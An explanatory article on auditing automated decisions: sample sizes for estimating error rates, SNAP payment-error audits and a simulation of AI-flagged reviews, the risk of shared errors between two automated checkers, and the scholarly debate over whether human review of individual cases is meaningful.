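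Estimating an error rate takes many more cases than showing that it is low. Rearranging the margin-of-error formula for catch rates gives the number needed:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of error. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, the organisation needs about 3,000 cases. It would need about as many if it made a million decisions a month instead of 100,000, because the size of the sample matters far more than the share of decisions it covers.

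At a 2% error rate, the 1,000 random cases in the insurer's budget give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Pooling three months of samples would reduce it to half a point if the decision rule and the mix of cases stayed the same.

The insurer may care more about noticing when things get worse. The US standards institute NIST explains how to plan for this in *Sample sizes required*. The insurer needs about 1,400 cases to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, with a one in 20 risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 cases, it has about a seven in ten chance of detecting that rise each month.

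A computer should draw the sample from the complete list of decisions. If a manager picks the cases, or reviewers can skip the long ones, none of these formulas apply.

### Small groups

Suppose 1% of the insurer's customers submit their records in a language other than English. A sample of 300 will contain about three of them. If all three decisions are correct, the error rate for the whole group could still be as high as 63%. Even the full 1,000 random cases would include only about ten people from the group, and if all ten decisions were correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 26%.

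Sampling the group separately solves this problem. Reading 300 of its roughly 1,000 decisions a month takes 50 hours. If the experts find no errors, the same limit of about 1% applies to that group's error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the same point about drug trials, where researchers can apply the rule of three to an age group or to one sex.

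To calculate the overall error rate, the insurer then has to weight each result by its share of all decisions. Suppose experts find 30 errors in 300 decisions from the group and 7 in 700 decisions about everyone else. Adding them up gives 37 errors in 1,000, or 3.7%. But the group accounts for only 1% of decisions, so the overall error rate is 1% × 10% + 99% × 1%, or about 1.1%. If the insurer published only that figure, it would hide the group's 10% error rate.

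### People outside the sample

At the error rates in the example, 1,000 random cases would contain about 28 wrong decisions. If the reviewers corrected all of them, about 2,770 people would still have a wrong decision that month. Each wrongly denied person has a one in 100 chance of being in the sample.

The sample can still help the others if the errors share a cause. If 12 of the 28 come from one entry on a list of accepted treatments, the insurer can correct the entry and search its records for everyone it affected. That search won't find someone whose scanned letter the software misread, because nobody else's case contains the same mistake.

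Measuring errors can be very different from correcting them, as in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how every state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits each month. State auditors reopen the files, interview the households again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is the amount overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits.

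This audit is much more thorough than a ten-minute review. From October 2027, a state where it finds a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of its residents' benefits, which could cost some states over a billion dollars a year. But the audit doesn't correct payments to households outside the sample. The error rate also leaves out people the state wrongly refused, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits. A state could therefore lower its rate while refusing more eligible people.

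### Checking food assistance before payment

Some states now have an experienced worker recheck certain cases before the state pays. A statistical model can select the cases by predicting which ones are likely to contain an error, but the worker still has to find the error. A language model could instead compare the documents with what the caseworker entered and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. It can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file refers to it.

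Chohlas-Wood simulated choosing cases by risk scores, by AI flags and by a combination of the two, in which reviewers first check the flagged cases, starting with the riskiest, and then search the unflagged ones. The simulation used payment errors that auditors had recorded in 2024. The estimated error rate started at 6% or more in 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia). Risk scores alone brought it below 6% in 25 of them, AI flags alone in 19 and the combination in 26. In the 25 where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

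Nobody tested an AI system on real SNAP files for this study, though. Only some of its inputs come from observation:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in household payments | Type, cause and amount | Auditors' records |
| Time to check all earned and unearned income | Under 5 minutes per case | Case study of one state |
| Search of one category, such as earned income | 10 minutes, with a 50% chance of correcting all its errors | Assumption |
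| AI flags | Raised for 80% of the errors that AI could detect; 80% of flags are real errors | Assumption |
| Check of one AI flag | 5 minutes, with an 80% chance of correcting a real error | Assumption |

The simulation allows 20 minutes to check two categories of income, which is hard to reconcile with the case study, where caseworkers checked the same two in under five minutes. When Chohlas-Wood halved the search time to five minutes per category, risk scores alone cost 3.5 times as much as the combination, down from seven times. The case study suggests a search time of about 2.5 minutes per category. If the ratio kept falling in proportion to search time, it would then be a little under two.

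The ratio also depends on how often searches succeed. It falls to 2.8 if an ordinary search corrects the errors 80% of the time, the same rate as an AI flag check. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, and the combination stayed cheaper in most places in every test. But ordinary searches could realistically be both quick and successful, which might remove most of the advantage. The "seven times" figure is therefore a reason to run a pilot but a poor basis for a state's budget.

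The number of jurisdictions that AI flags could help on their own depends heavily on which errors the AI can detect. With a narrower list of detectable errors, the flags brought only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6%. They brought all 27 below 6% when the list included income the applicant hadn't reported, but the AI would need information from outside the file to detect that income.

Chohlas-Wood also simulated a perfect risk score, which identified every case with an error but not where the error was. Risk scores alone still cost about three times as much as the combination, because reviewers had to search each case. If that holds in practice, telling reviewers what to check may save more time than choosing better cases for them. However, reviewers in the simulated combination checked only the flagged problem, so an error that the AI missed would remain even after a person had opened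 the case.

The simulation does not measure delays for applicants or extra requests for documents. A reviewer may need only five minutes to dismiss a false flag, but a family that has to find another payslip could wait days for food assistance.

### Adding a second automated check

In the SNAP simulation, AI would check a caseworker's decision. If software makes the first decision, an organisation can also have a second program check it, and have people review only the cases where the two programs disagree. This can work very well if the programs make different mistakes.

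Of the insurer's 100,000 automated decisions, 2,800 are wrong. If a second program is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the first, it repeats only 140 of those mistakes and disagrees with the other 2,660. It also disagrees with 4,860 correct decisions. People then have 7,520 cases to review, which ten reviewers can just about finish in a month.

Now suppose the second program is equally accurate but repeats half of the first program's mistakes, perhaps because a supplier trained both on the same past decisions.

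| | Unrelated errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the second program disputes | 2,660 | 1,400 |
| Correct decisions that it disputes | 4,860 | 3,600 |
| Cases sent to people | 7,520 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions on which both programs agree | 140 | 1,400 |

Shared errors make the check ten times worse at catching mistakes, while reducing people's review work by a third. A manager who tracked only the number of disagreements would probably prefer the worse arrangement.

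In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, but on 191 of those (21%) the label differed from the human coder's. If people had reviewed only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed, they would have seen none of these 191. Some may be the human coder's mistakes, since a question about a women's refuge could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare. All eight set-ups used the same model, so this is close to the worst case for shared errors, and the study doesn't show how often two companies' models would make the same mistake.

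Buying the second program from another company helps only if the programs also rely on different evidence. If both use the same incomplete summary of a patient's file, neither can detect what the summary leaves out. In Michigan, a useful second check might have compared each fraud finding with the employer's weekly pay records, or blocked the finding when only quarterly figures existed.

The insurer can measure the overlap by having experts read a random sample of the cases on which the two programs agree. In the example where the programs share half their errors, both are wrong in about 1.5% of those cases, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 15 errors, compared with one or two if the errors were unrelated.

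### Making fewer automated decisions

The insurer in the example could instead mark only the 6,800 weakest claims for denial and pay the other 13,200 that its software now denies. Its ten reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each denial and still read 1,000 random cases.

Cigna once found that paying small claims can be cheaper than reviewing them. If a doctor's time costs $100 an hour, reviewing a claim costs about $17, so the company saves money by paying any smaller claim without review. For larger claims, it has to compare the extra payments it would make without review with the cost of 16 more reviewers.

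Deciding in people's favor when nobody has time to review their cases suits small bills better than jobs or loans. An employer with one vacancy can't accept everyone whose application it has no time to read. Instead of using software to reject people, it could draw a random shortlist that managers can read in full. That would be arbitrary, but so is a ranking that nobody has tested, and applicants would at least know how they were ruled out.

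The insurer can use the random sample to decide where to reduce automation. If reviewers find errors in 30% of the sampled decisions about one type of treatment and 1% of the others, the insurer can send all decisions about that treatment to people and keep the rest automated. Until it corrects the rule, it should also stop showing reviewers the software's recommendation in those cases, since a recommendation that is wrong so often may do more harm than good.

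### Whether each person is owed a human decision

The options so far differ mainly in how many errors they catch, but two scholars disagree with this framing. Ben Green, a legal and policy scholar, doubts that reviewing individual cases should be the main safeguard. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, thinks some people are owed individual judgment even if it doesn't reduce errors.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty software look acceptable and help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

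Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public then reviews that justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval. An agency could still keep human reviewers under this proposal, but it would have to show beforehand that they improve its decisions. A test with seeded cases would be good evidence of this.

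In a *Lancet* Viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance", according to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), *Who's really in the loop?* They argue that clinicians' working conditions don't let them question software properly, and that a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and let community-run bodies suspend harmful systems.

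*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. The doctor can accept the result and risk an unnecessary biopsy, or reject it, which means documenting and justifying the choice and risking harm to the patient if the tool was right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

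These are arguments about responsibility more than new measurements of how well reviewers perform, and they mostly concern a doctor with a patient to examine. Someone approving a batch of insurance denials has less time and information, so the case against relying on that person alone is, if anything, stronger.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human review for a different reason, individual justice. He uses the term to mean judging a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can provide this. A model trained on past decisions generalises by design, treating each new applicant like earlier people with similar data.

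This argument applies even when the error rate is low. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and one woman missed hers because her child was in intensive care. The software may have applied the rule correctly, and an audit might count the decision as correct. She could still reasonably complain that nobody considered why she missed them.

A reviewer with 47 seconds per case won't consider a person's individual circumstances. At that volume, requiring a person to look at every case gives nobody individual justice, and it uses up hours in which reviewers could have properly considered 7,800 people's cases. Binns also warns that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequities. Choosing cases by risk score sends reviewers those that resemble earlier errors, which may leave out people whose circumstances are unusual.

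Binns's argument is most convincing when the rule leaves room for discretion and the outcome is serious, such as detention, dismissal or the loss of care at home. In those cases an organisation should automate only as many adverse decisions as its staff can properly consider. The argument is much weaker for a duplicate bill, where there is little about the person to consider. A tested rule with an easy way to correct mistakes should be enough there.

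Green's public review would be a good place to decide which decisions belong in which group, because an agency trying to save money has a reason to put too many of them in the group with duplicate bills. His proposal covers only government, so a regulator would have to sort the decisions made by private insurers and employers. If 2,000 of the insurer's 20,000 denials would end a treatment already under way, reading those 2,000 properly would take 333 hours. The team could still read 1,000 random cases and 4,800 of the other denials that month.
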